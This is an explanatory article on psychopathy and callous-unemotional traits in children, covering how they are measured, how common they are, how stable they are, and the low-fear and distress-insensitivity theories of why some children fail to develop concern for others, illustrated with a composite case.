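# Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits: when ordinary upbringing does not instil concern for others

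## What psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits are

Psychopathy is an adult personality pattern of shallow emotion, lack of remorse and empathy, manipulativeness and, on most measures, impulsive antisocial conduct. Psychologists generally avoid the word for children and instead use the term callous-unemotional (CU) traits, which refers to low guilt, low empathy, shallow emotion and little concern about other people or their own performance in children and adolescents. CU traits are the childhood counterpart of psychopathy's emotional core, and they raise the risk of adult psychopathy but do not make it inevitable. Most research on them involves children who also have conduct problems (persistent aggression, defiance, lying, theft or rule-breaking), though a child can have either without the other.

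This case is a composite of features that recur in the research, not a description of a real child. A nine-year-old boy lives with his parents, an older sister and a younger brother. The parents are affectionate, somewhat inconsistent about bedtimes, and have never hit anyone. The sister and brother are kind. The boy knows which teacher responds to flattery and which friend will take the blame for him. He also knows that his brother is terrified of the dark, and he shuts him in a cupboard until the brother hands over a tablet. When his mother asks about it, he correctly says that it was wrong and that his brother was frightened. He apologises once he sees that an apology will get the tablet back. Losing the tablet for a week does not change what he does the next time, and his brother's crying does not seem to have bothered him.

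### Measuring psychopathy in adults

The modern concept of psychopathy goes back to Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who wrote in the 1940s. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Cleckley defined psychopathy by personality, including a lack of remorse, an incapacity for love and a convincing outward normality, and held that many psychopathic people never commit a crime. The psychologist Robert Hare drew on that description for the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which has become the standard instrument in prisons. A rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off is 30, though some researchers take 25 as a sign of "subclinical" psychopathy. Because Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, it includes items such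 as juvenile delinquency, revocation of parole and criminal versatility, on which someone the police have never caught is unlikely to score.

The items fall into two factors. Factor 1 is interpersonal and affective, and includes glib charm, grandiosity and lack of remorse. Factor 2 is social deviance, and includes a need for stimulation, impulsivity, poor control of behaviour and early offending. Researchers often split these further into four facets (interpersonal, affective, lifestyle and antisocial). The distinction matters because people with similar total scores can have different traits. *Psychopathic traits and offender characteristics* compared 57 adolescent boys who had killed with 57 adult men. Their average totals did not differ reliably (18.1 for the boys and 20.2 for the men), but the men scored well above the boys on Factor 1 (8.3 against 5.5). Concern for others belongs to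 Factor 1, so a study that reports only PCL-R totals may reveal little about it.

Psychopathy is also narrower than antisocial personality disorder, the diagnosis psychiatrists give adults for aggression, impulsivity and violating others' rights. According to *Understanding the development of psychopathy* (Viding and McCrory, 2017), only a minority of people with that diagnosis reach the PCL-R threshold.

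Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, for example, is based on Christopher Patrick's model of psychopathy as three separable dispositions: boldness (social confidence, calm under stress and a taste for risk), meanness (callous disregard for others and a readiness to exploit them) and disinhibition (weak control over impulses). Meanness is the closest of the three to CU traits. Boldness is the contested one, since several instruments have no separate scale for it, and a fearless, charming, law-abiding person can score as rather psychopathic on one questionnaire but not on another.

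### Measuring CU traits in children

The most common measure of callous-unemotional traits is the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU), which a parent, a teacher or the young person can fill in. It has 24 statements in three groups, each statement scored from 0 ("not at all true") to 3 ("definitely true"). *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits* (Henry, Pingault and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from each group: "I do not care whom I hurt to get what I want" (callous), "I try not to hurt others' feelings", scored in reverse (uncaring), and "I hide my feelings from others" (unemotional). Parents of British 16-year-old twins gave boys an average of about 20 points out of 72 and girls about 16.

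The unemotional items are the weak part of the measure. They correlate only loosely with the other two groups of items, and earlier studies found no link between unemotional scores and delinquency or aggression. This is unsurprising because shy or unhappy teenagers also hide their feelings.

For clinical use, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lets a clinician add the specifier "with limited prosocial emotions" to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, the psychiatric category for severe conduct problems. Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen (2021), in *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children*, set out the rule. The child must have shown at least two of four features over the past 12 months, in more than one relationship and setting:

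- lack of remorse or guilt
- lack of empathy
- unconcern about performance in important areas
- shallow or deficient affect

Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen estimate that 25 to 30% of children with severe conduct disorder qualify. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* (Pisano, Muratori and colleagues, 2017) reports that 12 to 46% of young people with the disorder have significant CU traits.

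None of this justifies calling a child a psychopath. Viding and McCrory consider the label inaccurate as well as harsh, because the traits are not fixed in childhood and psychiatrists reserve personality-disorder diagnoses for adults. Even *Psychopathic Traits in Adult versus Adolescent Males*, which finds that Hare's four facets fit adolescent offenders as well as adult ones, does not treat this as a reason to diagnose young people.

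### How common psychopathy is

Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of adults outside prisons and clinics, covering 11,497 people, and estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, and the average varies greatly with the instrument used and the people tested.

| Group | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
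| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

These figures rest on very different definitions of psychopathy. Some studies required a PCL-R total of 30. Two counted people as psychopathic if they scored 3 or more on at least 8 of 16 questionnaire items. Three counted people who scored more than two standard deviations above a questionnaire's norm, which identifies unusually high scorers whether or not they form a distinct group. The organisational figure comes from only three studies and 668 people. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed instrument and sample type together, the effect of the instrument just missed statistical significance, so part of the gap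 between 1.2% and 5.4% may reflect differences in the types of people given each test.

The PCL-R figure is the fairest one to compare with prison rates, because nearly everyone assessing prisoners uses the same checklist. In the North American reference samples, 15.7% of male prisoners and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or higher. For the general population, the evidence supports little more than an estimate of around 1% on the strict measure and several times that on looser ones.

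### How many children go on to adult psychopathy

Most children who score high on CU traits do not become psychopathic adults, as Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen stress. The size of that majority depends on which children are counted as high scorers. In a Brazilian birth cohort, *Conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits in pre-schoolers* puts 14.8% of four-year-olds in a group with raised CU traits alone and another 16.3% in a group with conduct problems as well, about 31% in all. On the most pessimistic assumption, that every psychopathic adult was once in one of these groups, about one child in seven from them would go on to psychopathy if adult prevalence is 4.5%, and about one in 26 if it is 1.2%. This calculation combines figures from different countries and instruments.

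Only follow-up studies can answer the question for the most severe cases, because the same arithmetic doesn't work for them. Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen cite a British survey in which 2% of 5- to 16-year-olds had severe conduct disorder and 46% of those scored high on CU traits. That is roughly 0.9% of all children, no more than the strict adult figure.

Hachtel, Jenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in former at-risk adolescents*, retested 143 people ten years after they had lived, as teenagers, in Swiss welfare and justice institutions. Average scores had fallen. On the CU scale, about a fifth of participants had dropped by more than measurement error could explain, and well under a tenth had risen by that much. Most showed no reliable change, but the scale was noisy enough that a score had to move by more than three points to count as changed,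 and the teenage average was only about 11. Participants rated themselves, and many of the original group did not return for the retest. Across other studies, the correlation between earlier and later CU scores ranges from 0.27 to 0.84, which *The Role of Callous-Unemotional Traits on Adolescent Positive and Negative Emotional Reactivity* cites as evidence of relative stability. A correlation of 0.27 would leave over nine-tenths of the variation in later scores unexplained.

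A child with high callous-unemotional (CU) scores may not become a psychopathic adult, for several reasons. Some high scores reflect adolescence, as CU scores peak at 14 to 15, while relational skills are still developing. *Callous and Unemotional Traits as Precursors to the Development of Female Psychopathy*, a review of research on girls, concludes that CU traits lead towards adult psychopathy because they worsen conduct problems, so a cold child who stays out of trouble may never develop it. Surroundings also matter. Lynam, Loeber and Stouthamer-Loeber (2008), in *Stability of Psychopathy From Adolescence Into Adulthood*, followed 271 boys from age 13 to 24 and found that physical punishment and delinquent friends altered how well the early psychopathy score predicted the later one.

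*Predictive validity of callous-unemotional traits measured in early adolescence* (McMahon, Witkiewitz and Kotler, 2010) found that, in a sample of 754, callous-unemotional traits at about age 12 helped to predict later arrests and antisocial personality disorder, even after accounting for conduct problems.

### Primary and secondary variants

Children with the same CU score can differ sharply in anxiety. Researchers call CU traits with low anxiety the primary variant and think it is mainly inherited. They call CU traits with high anxiety the secondary variant and often link it to maltreatment. The distinction comes from the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman, who saw some psychopathic adults as emotionally damaged rather than lacking in emotion. Laboratory work gives it some support. Viding and McCrory describe early evidence that anxious children with CU traits over-react to emotional images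 and faces, much as maltreated children do, while non-anxious children with CU traits under-react.

The primary and secondary variants are less closely linked to causes than their labels suggest. Todorov, Kohls and colleagues (2024), in *Maltreatment and parenting in youth with primary and secondary callous-unemotional traits*, compared 885 young people with conduct disorder and 946 typically developing ones. Young people with either variant had experienced more abuse, neglect and poor parenting than the typically developing group. The two variants differed clearly in anxiety, but their levels of maltreatment and poor parenting were similar.

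Twin research points more towards the original theory. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous-unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) found in two samples that influences which make siblings differ affected CU traits more as anxiety rose. In the larger sample, genetic influence also weakened. *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds* (Humayun, Kahn and colleagues, 2013) found strong genetic influence in both variants, but had only 119 children in the anxious group. It seems safest to treat anxiety as a useful marker of how a child responds to the world, but a poor guide to what any one child has been through. The boy with the cupboard, who was untroubled throughout, resembles the primary variant.

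### Empathy, reward and punishment

A child who reads people well but does not care about them has cognitive empathy without much affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person thinks or feels, and it draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and viewpoints to others. Affective empathy is feeling something oneself in response to another person's feelings. Pisano and colleagues report abnormal affective empathy in young people with CU traits and call the evidence on cognitive empathy more controversial. Viding and McCrory cite work in which such children showed weak brain responses to others' pain but had no difficulty understanding whether someone had acted on purpose. On average, though, they are worse than other children at recognising fearful and sad faces, and the Brazilian four-year-olds with higher CU traits did worse in several areas of development,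 including language. Some children with CU traits therefore do read people well without caring about them, but the average child in the group probably does not fit that description.

The other main line of research concerns learning from consequences. In fear conditioning, a person learns to fear a neutral signal, such as a tone, that has been paired with something unpleasant, such as a shock. In passive avoidance learning, the person learns not to repeat an action that has been punished. Both depend on noticing when an outcome is worse than expected, which researchers call a prediction error. Viding and McCrory describe an experiment in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps to track the value of outcomes, fell after an unexpected punishment in typical children and in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, but not in children with conduct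 problems and CU traits. Later studies suggest that such learning difficulties may accompany conduct problems in general, which would make them a poor explanation of callousness in particular.

### What it means to fail to learn a value

Knowing a norm, following it under supervision and caring about what it protects are three different things. The boy knows he shouldn't frighten his brother and can say so. He probably obeys while his mother is in the room. But he has no concern for his brother's fear, which the norm exists to prevent. Adults can find out whether a child knows a norm by asking him, and whether he follows it under supervision by watching him, but they can tell whether he cares only from what he does when he thinks nobody is looking and he would gain by hurting someone.

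The puzzling failure to learn values in these children is a lack of concern for others, even though they know the rules and often follow them. The usual instruments do not clearly separate this lack of concern from rule-breaking. Many PCL-R items record broken rules regardless of the reason. The ICU comes closer to measuring concern itself. One of its items, which states that the child's ideas of right and wrong differ from other people's, barely correlated with the rest, and Henry and colleagues dropped it. They thought it too unspecific, since people differ over right and wrong for many reasons. The weak correlation at least fits the idea that most callous children do not have an unusual moral code.

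### What "ordinary upbringing" can and cannot mean

An ordinary upbringing here means that the parents neither abuse nor neglect the child, and that much the same care produced considerate siblings. The composite family is ordinary in this sense, but the boy and his sister may still have had different childhoods. Viding and McCrory point out that parents soon run out of the usual strategies with a child who shows little remorse and little interest in approval, and turn to harsher ones, so the parenting an observer records is partly a response to the child. Parents also pass on both genes and habits, which is one reason the moderate-to-strong heritability of CU traits does not by itself rule out the influence of the home.

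Parents who look unremarkable may also differ in ways that matter. In *Maternal psychopathic traits prospectively predict youth callous-unemotional traits*, Thomson and James (2026) found that among 99 adolescents with conduct disorder, mothers' psychopathic traits were associated with their children's CU traits over the following year. The figures from Todorov and colleagues also mean that many children with CU traits and conduct disorder, including those of the primary variant, did not have an ordinary upbringing in any sense, so the puzzle concerns only the children who did.

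### Five views of what is missing

Researchers disagree about why such children do not develop concern for others. One long-standing view is that they lack the fear needed to learn from punishment. A rival view is that, unlike most children, they do not find it unpleasant to see others in distress. Others argue that closeness and approval reward these children too little to shape them. Some researchers think psychopathic people can take in others' feelings but do so only when it serves a goal. Sceptics of all these views deny that the science shows an inborn moral deficit in the first place.

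## The view that they lack the fear through which punishment teaches

The low-fear theory holds that some people are hard to frighten by temperament, and therefore don't learn from ordinary punishment what most children learn from it. The theory goes back to David Lykken, an American psychologist who tested prisoners for his doctoral research and published the results in 1957. The psychologists Don Fowles and Christopher Patrick later helped develop it.

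### How fear might turn into conscience

Suppose a girl hits a friend and her parents send her to her room, which she hates. Through fear conditioning, she comes to connect the bad feeling with what led up to it, so the next time she is about to hit someone, the thought alone makes her uneasy enough to hold back. After enough repetitions, the unease comes even when no parent is nearby, and she experiences it as a sense that hitting is wrong. On this view, her conscience began as a learned fear of the forbidden act. Gao and colleagues (2010) describe much the same sequence in *Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime*, and add that someone who never acquires the fear will lack a conscience.

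When a child's fear is weak, punishment does not make the thought of misbehaving again unpleasant. The child may still dislike the punishment while it lasts and be able to explain what it was for. The boy with the cupboard fits this description well.

The theory is attractive largely because it can explain callousness without bad parenting. The same telling-off can alarm a sister and leave her brother unmoved, so one household can produce both a considerate child and a callous one. Lykken based a classification on this idea, as Fowles recounts in the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998* (1998). Lykken reserved the word "psychopath" for people whose antisocial behaviour owes a lot to a low-fear temperament, and used "sociopath" for those whose criminality he attributed to their surroundings, above all to poor parenting.

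### Lykken's buzzer and maze

Lykken used Cleckley's criteria to identify psychopathic prisoners and gave them two tests. One was a fear-conditioning test in which a buzzer warned of an electric shock. Alarm makes people sweat, and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes can detect alarm that a person doesn't mention. The psychopathic prisoners showed less of this response than the comparison group while waiting for the shock.

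The other test was a maze that Lykken built from parts of a pinball machine. It had 20 steps, with four choices at each. One choice moved the player to the next step, and one of the three wrong choices gave a shock. The psychopathic prisoners learned the correct route as fast as the others, but they were worse at avoiding the choices that gave a shock.

Prisoners who were bored, uncooperative or slow to learn would have made more errors of every kind, but these men learned normally from success and poorly from pain, on the same machine and in the same session. The maze results don't show whether they failed to anticipate the shock or simply didn't mind it much, though the buzzer experiment suggests that a failure to anticipate it was at least part of the problem.

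Robert Hare and others repeated the skin-conductance finding many times. Lorber (2004), in *Psychophysiology of Aggression, Psychopathy, and Conduct Problems*, pooled 95 studies and found low skin conductance during laboratory tasks in both psychopathy and conduct problems. Lorber also found it at rest, so a small reading before a shock might reflect a person's generally low skin conductance rather than a lack of fear. The better experiments therefore compare each person's reaction to a warning signal with their reaction to a safe one.

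### Knowing that pain is coming

Birbaumer, Veit and colleagues (2005), in *Deficient Fear Conditioning in Psychopathy*, made that comparison in a brain scanner. They showed neutral faces to ten psychopathic offenders and ten healthy men of similar age and education, and used painful pressure as the punishment. The healthy men learned to fear the faces that came before pain. Their skin reacted to those faces, they rated them as more unpleasant, and activity rose in a brain circuit that includes the amygdala, which is central to conditioned fear. The psychopathic men showed no significant activity in that circuit, no conditioned skin response and no change in how pleasant they found the faces.

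Yet they knew which faces meant pain. They gave normal estimates of how likely the pressure was to follow and normal ratings of how aroused they felt. This is the best laboratory illustration of the gap the theory describes, in which a person can state the consequence correctly but isn't deterred by it.

But each group had only ten men, and the comparison men came from the general public, so the experiment can't separate the effects of psychopathy from those of a criminal life. Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013), in *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, partly avoided this problem by studying 14 offenders who all had high PCL-R scores and comparing them with one another. Those with higher scores on the affective facet, which covers shallow emotion and lack of empathy, had weaker conditioned fear. However, they rated the face paired with the shock more negatively, whereas the men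 in the 2005 experiment had shown no such change, and the samples are too small to resolve this disagreement.

### The case that fear is the specific problem

Marsh (2013), in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, gives perhaps the strongest version of the argument. Marsh defines fear as the state that accompanies the anticipation of something unpleasant and promotes escape or avoidance, and argues that it is the only basic emotion for which there is strong, consistent evidence of a deficit in psychopathy. Anger, especially when something blocks a goal, and excitement at the prospect of a reward both seem to be normal or even heightened. This pattern would not make sense if psychopathic people were emotionally flat in general.

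Some of Marsh's evidence comes from the startle reflex. A sudden noise makes people blink, and most people blink harder if they are already looking at something threatening. Patrick and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders did not blink harder when they looked at pictures such as aimed weapons, particularly if they scored high on Factor 1. Marsh also draws on people's own accounts. One of Hare's interviewees, a bank robber, had watched a teller vomit with fear and could not understand why. When asked how he would feel with a gun pointed at him, he talked about what he would do. In another study, adolescents with psychopathic traits reported feeling fear less often and less intensely than other adolescents, and two of them said they had never felt it.

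Marsh then compares psychopathy with amygdala damage. People with such damage show many of the same abnormalities, including a weak startle reflex, poor aversive conditioning, trouble recognising fear in faces and voices, and less fear of their own. All of these measures concern fear, so the parallel doesn't establish that losing fear makes a person callous. Marsh also points out that most brain injuries happen in late adolescence or adulthood, which makes them a poor guide to what a child would learn while growing up without normal fear.

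### A test at age three and a criminal record at 23

If weak fear disrupts moral learning, it should appear before the bad behaviour does. Gao and colleagues could test this because researchers in Mauritius had measured fear conditioning in 1,795 three-year-olds in the early 1970s. The children heard a warning tone, which was followed by a harsh noise two times in three, and a safe tone, which was never followed by the noise.

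Twenty years later, 137 members of the group had a conviction for a property, drug, violent or serious driving offence. Gao and colleagues matched each of them with two people without convictions who were alike in sex, ethnicity and social adversity, which was scored from social workers' visits to the home at age three. As toddlers, the people without convictions had reacted more strongly to the warning tone than to the safe one, by about a third of a standard deviation. The future offenders had shown no such difference.

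This finding is valuable because neither prison nor a criminal career can explain a reaction at age three. However, the effect is small, as the published statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen offender would have had weaker conditioning than a randomly chosen non-offender about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true link could be stronger, because the measure was rough and used three trials with each tone.

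Yu Gao told ABC News, in *'Fearless' 3-Year-Olds Might Be Tomorrow's Criminals* (2009), that not all children with poor fear conditioning become criminals and not all criminals had the early deficit. The study also tracked convictions and did not measure psychopathy or concern for others at 23. Fear of getting caught should deter people from crime whether or not they care about anyone, so the result supports the theory more directly as an explanation of lawbreaking than of callousness.

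### Learning which numbers to leave alone

Passive avoidance is the laboratory task that most closely resembles learning not to misbehave, because the right response is to do nothing. In *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004) gave such a task to 19 people with psychopathy and 21 comparison participants. Participants saw one number at a time and could respond or hold back. Responding to four of the eight numbers earned points (1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000), and responding to the other four lost the same amounts. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, which used the task later, describes ten rounds in which each number appeared once, for a total of 80 trials. Responding to a losing number is a passive avoidance error, and ignoring a winning one is an omission error.

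A player who responds to every number finishes with zero points, because the gains and losses cancel out. One who responds to every number in the first round, to find out what each does, and then only to the winning numbers would finish with 36,909 points. Failing to learn about the losing number with the smallest penalty would reduce that total by only 9 points, compared with 18,000 for the one with the largest. A player who feels losses in proportion to their size should therefore take most care over the numbers with the largest penalties.

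The comparison group's performance varied with the size of the loss. The psychopathic group made more passive avoidance errors overall, and their performance didn't vary with the size of the loss, though it did vary with the size of the reward, as the comparison group's did. So these participants could follow the task and tell a large gain from a small one, but they had trouble holding back from losing numbers, however large the loss.

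This closely matches Lykken's maze, except that losing points in a game is annoying but hardly frightens anyone. The experiment may therefore have detected a general weakness in learning from bad outcomes, of which weak fear would be only one part.

An older experiment is harder for the low-fear theory to explain. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave 60 prisoners a similar task for money. When responding could bring either a gain or a loss, psychopathic prisoners made more passive avoidance errors than the others. When their only goal was to avoid losses, they did as well as the others. If losses had no effect on them, they should have done badly both times. A defender of the theory can reply that fear matters most when a person is also tempted to act, which is how Fowles describes passive avoidance. Even so, these prisoners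 could learn from punishment. Newman's explanation, discussed in a later section, is that pursuing a goal narrows their attention.

People may also fail to learn from punishment because they don't work out which of their actions caused it. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* gives this explanation for insensitivity in members of the general public, who earned points from two responses, one of which also led to a warning signal and a loss. They weren't selected for psychopathic traits, so the explanation may not apply to people who have them. Still, failing to change after punishment doesn't prove that someone is fearless.

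Most of this research used adult offenders. The closest evidence on young people comes from *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder*, in which 178 adolescents, 101 of them with conduct disorder, did a passive avoidance task in a scanner. Among those with the disorder, the more severe their CU traits were, the less their brain responses differed between reward and punishment. Irritability showed no such link. This is some evidence against the suspicion that poor learning from punishment goes with conduct problems of every kind. In *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence*, 742 young people did a version of the same task. Learning from punishment changed over those years while learning from reward stayed stable, so a poor score may not mean the same thing at nine as at 16.

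### Detecting a threat and feeling afraid

Researchers have used the word "fear" for several things, including a sweating palm, a blink, a brain response and the experience of being scared. Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Erik Bulten and Inti Brazil distinguished between these in a review and meta-analysis, which Medical Xpress summarised in *Psychopaths feel fear but see no danger* (2016). They found good evidence that psychopathic people have trouble detecting threats and reacting to them automatically, but little evidence that their conscious experience of fear is weaker.

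This counts against both the popular image of the fearless psychopath and Marsh's claim that psychopathic people feel less fear. Self-reports may not be able to settle whether they do. The bank robber said he supposed he would be afraid if somebody pointed a gun at him, and a questionnaire would record that as fear, even though he described no bodily feeling.

The theory can be amended to fit the distinction. A conscience that grew out of fear would have to work automatically, making the child uneasy before he has thought about consequences. A child who becomes afraid only once he notices a danger would still not learn what punishment teaches.

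*Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) pooled 12 studies of 1,112 male offenders to examine which psychopathic traits go with weak automatic responses to threat. The studies used measures such as startle, skin conductance and brain activity. Higher scores on Factor 1 of the PCL-R went with weaker responses, with a correlation of −0.22. The correlation was practically zero for Factor 2 and −0.05 for the total score. This helps the theory because it links weak responses to the part of the checklist that includes lack of remorse, rather than to simple rule-breaking. But a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in threat responses.

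*Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, however, found more amygdala activity where the theory predicts less. Participants with the low-anxiety, primary variant showed brain activity consistent with stronger expression of fear, while those with the anxious, secondary variant showed activity consistent with its suppression. This is almost the reverse of the usual account, which attributes low fear to the primary variant.

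*Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, a 2025 study, provides some evidence that psychopathic traits are linked to approaching frightening things and apparently enjoying them. Someone who enjoys fear would still feel it, but it would be unlikely to keep him away from anything.

### Fearless people who care, and cautious people who don't

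Many people who are hard to frighten are kind. Lykken knew this, and according to *antisocial personality*, a textbook page, he connected the fearless temperament with certain heroic types. A firefighter and a confident thief may react to danger in much the same way. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska's work suggests that a warm bond with a parent can build a conscience in fearless children. Low fear therefore can't be sufficient for callousness. At most it makes concern harder to learn through punishment, and something else must explain why some fearless children learn it another way and others don't.

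Patrick and Fowles, who carried Lykken's theory forward, helped to produce some of the most telling evidence on this point. In *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, Bertoldi, Patrick and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,082 twins and triplets aged nine or ten in Los Angeles. Each child watched numbers count down from 12 to zero, when a very loud burst of noise came. Parents rated children who sweated less during the countdown as slightly bolder, but did not rate them as meaner, either at the time or about five years later.

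The one exception was that children who had reacted less to the countdown rated themselves as slightly meaner at 14 or 15, with a correlation of −0.08. The correlation between reaction to the countdown and parent-rated boldness was about as small, at −0.07, which accounts for half of one per cent of the variation. These figures probably understate the true relationships, since the boldness scale was not very reliable and a burst of noise is a crude stand-in for a parent's disapproval. Those problems less easily explain why boldness and meanness were practically unrelated at nine or ten, with a correlation of −0.03. If fearlessness were a main cause of callousness, the bolder children should on average have been meaner.

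The low-fear theory also has a deeper gap, because fear of punishment teaches caution rather than concern for others. The theory can explain why a boy should hold back even when nobody is watching, since conditioned fear attaches to the act itself. But even if the thought of shutting his brother in the cupboard always makes him uneasy, that gives him no reason to comfort his brother when a power cut leaves the house dark, because learning to fear punished acts does not make his brother's fear matter to him.

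Defenders can reply that inhibition comes first and concern later. A child who pauses before hurting someone at least has a chance to notice how the other person feels. That may be right, but some other process must then explain how concern develops. Patrick's own model of psychopathy already allows for one, since in that model the core of meanness is a weak capacity for closeness to other people, and fearlessness is a contributing factor.

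## The view that other people's distress does not feel bad to them

Most people find it unpleasant to see someone frightened or in tears, even when they don't expect to be punished. The psychologist James Blair thinks this reaction teaches young children not to hurt others, and that it is weak in psychopathic people. In 1995 he attributed it to a "violence inhibition mechanism". He later built the idea into a broader account of the brain, the integrated emotion systems model.

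### A brake on aggression

In various social species, an animal that is losing a fight can stop the attack by showing submission. Blair proposed that signs of distress, such as a frightened face or crying, have a similar effect on people. Metapsychology's book review *The Psychopath* describes the mechanism as innate and common to many mammals. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* treats registering the distress and then stopping the attack as separate stages. It also cites research in which a sad face halted children's aggression.

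A brake of this kind works only once the victim is already upset. To explain why most children hold back beforehand, Blair relies on conditioning, as the low-fear theory does. But in Blair's account, when a girl pushes her friend and the friend cries, the crying rather than punishment makes the girl uneasy about pushing anyone again. If crying doesn't bother her, it won't stop her at the time or teach her to hold back later. Blair also predicted that psychopathic people would not properly distinguish harmful acts from breaches of convention. A later section examines the test of this prediction.

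### Why a victim may teach better than a parent

In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair argues that a victim's distress is much better suited than a parent's punishment to teaching children not to hurt others. People and animals learn to fear whatever best predicts an unpleasant event. A smack usually comes some time after the misdeed, and only if an adult has found out and is willing to use force. The adult is therefore the best predictor of the smack, so the child learns to fear that particular parent. The victim's distress comes straight after the act, whether or not an adult is at home. A child can even learn from it by watching someone else hurt the victim.

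On the low-fear theory, the problem with the boy who shut his brother in the cupboard is that losing the tablet did not make him uneasy about doing it again. On Blair's theory, the problem is that his brother's crying did not work as a punishment, as it should have. A fearless child who hates to see others cry could still develop a conscience, which would explain the kind firefighter.

A study of 337 children aged three to seven comes close to testing the two theories against each other. Parents gave their children separate ratings for lack of concern for others and insensitivity to punishment. Díaz-Vázquez, López-Romero and Romero (2024) report in *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* that the children with low concern were worse at recognising fearful faces but not angry or happy ones. Children who were insensitive to punishment recognised all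 of these faces as well as other children did. So the two problems are at least partly separate, and trouble recognising other people's fear goes with lack of concern, as Blair would expect.

### What the amygdala adds

The amygdala, a small cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain, helps a person register whether something is good or bad and connect that value with what came before it. According to the integrated emotion systems model, this is how harmful acts come to feel bad.

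When the girl pushes her friend, one set of brain cells represents the push, and the friend's frightened face activates cells in the amygdala. Connections between cells that are active together grow stronger, a process called Hebbian learning. Eventually, just thinking of pushing activates the amygdala. *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (Blair, 2007) describes how the amygdala then signals the expected bad outcome to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which represents it so that other systems can use it to choose what to do. According to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, happy faces act as rewards in the same system.

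Blair suggested three faults that could disrupt this learning. Too little information about unpleasant events might reach the amygdala, its cells might respond too weakly, or the connections might fail to strengthen. He did not expect researchers to tell these apart soon, and each would have much the same effect.

Conditioned fear also depends on the amygdala, so the model can explain most of the evidence for the low-fear theory. This makes the model broader, but it also means that only evidence about reactions to other people's distress can show which theory is right.

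Psychopathic people do normally on some tasks that seem to depend on the amygdala, such as working out someone's state of mind from the eyes. Blair doesn't claim that their amygdala is damaged, and these results mean that the model requires a more selective fault. Nobody has yet specified one precisely enough to predict which amygdala tasks will be normal.

The frontal part of the model may help to explain how the problem changes with age. In reversal tasks, people must stop choosing something that used to bring a reward. Blair reports that psychopathic adults had difficulty even when a choice that had always been rewarded was now never rewarded. Children with raised scores on a screening test for psychopathic traits managed that change but struggled with less clear-cut ones. One possible reason is that weak signals from the amygdala increasingly disrupt the development of the frontal cortex.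 Another is that years of heavy drinking and drug use harm the adults' performance. These results can't show which explanation is right, because the children and the adults were different people.

Circumstances also matter a lot in the model, because lacking an inhibition against hurting people doesn't give anyone a motive to do it. Blair expects people with this problem to be more likely to offend if they have few other ways to get money or respect.

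### Recognising fear and sadness

If other people's distress has little effect on a child, he may also be slow to notice it. In one of Blair's early experiments, 51 boys aged nine to 17 watched faces change gradually into an emotional expression. The 20 with high scores for psychopathic traits needed a stronger expression before they recognised sadness, and they more often mistook fear for another emotion. They did as well as the others on happiness, anger, disgust and surprise. In a similar experiment with voices, 22 high-scoring boys had particular trouble recognising fear but not sadness.

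Later results are much less consistent. Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues describe a study of 1,263 young people in which those with conduct disorder and high CU traits were worse than the comparison group at recognising emotions in general, but had no special difficulty with fear or sadness. In *Callous–Unemotional Traits and Emotion Perception Accuracy and Bias in Youths*, 293 middle-school pupils took a similar test, and those with higher CU traits did worse mainly on fearful and angry faces. Blair's theory doesn't predict trouble with angry faces, which signal a threat to the viewer rather than the other person's distress.

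Sadness should matter to Blair's theory as much as fear, since a hurt child is often sad. But Marsh notes that studies of psychopathy find difficulty with sad expressions less consistently than with fearful ones, and that the effects for sadness are generally smaller. This fits an account centred on fear slightly better than one centred on distress in general.

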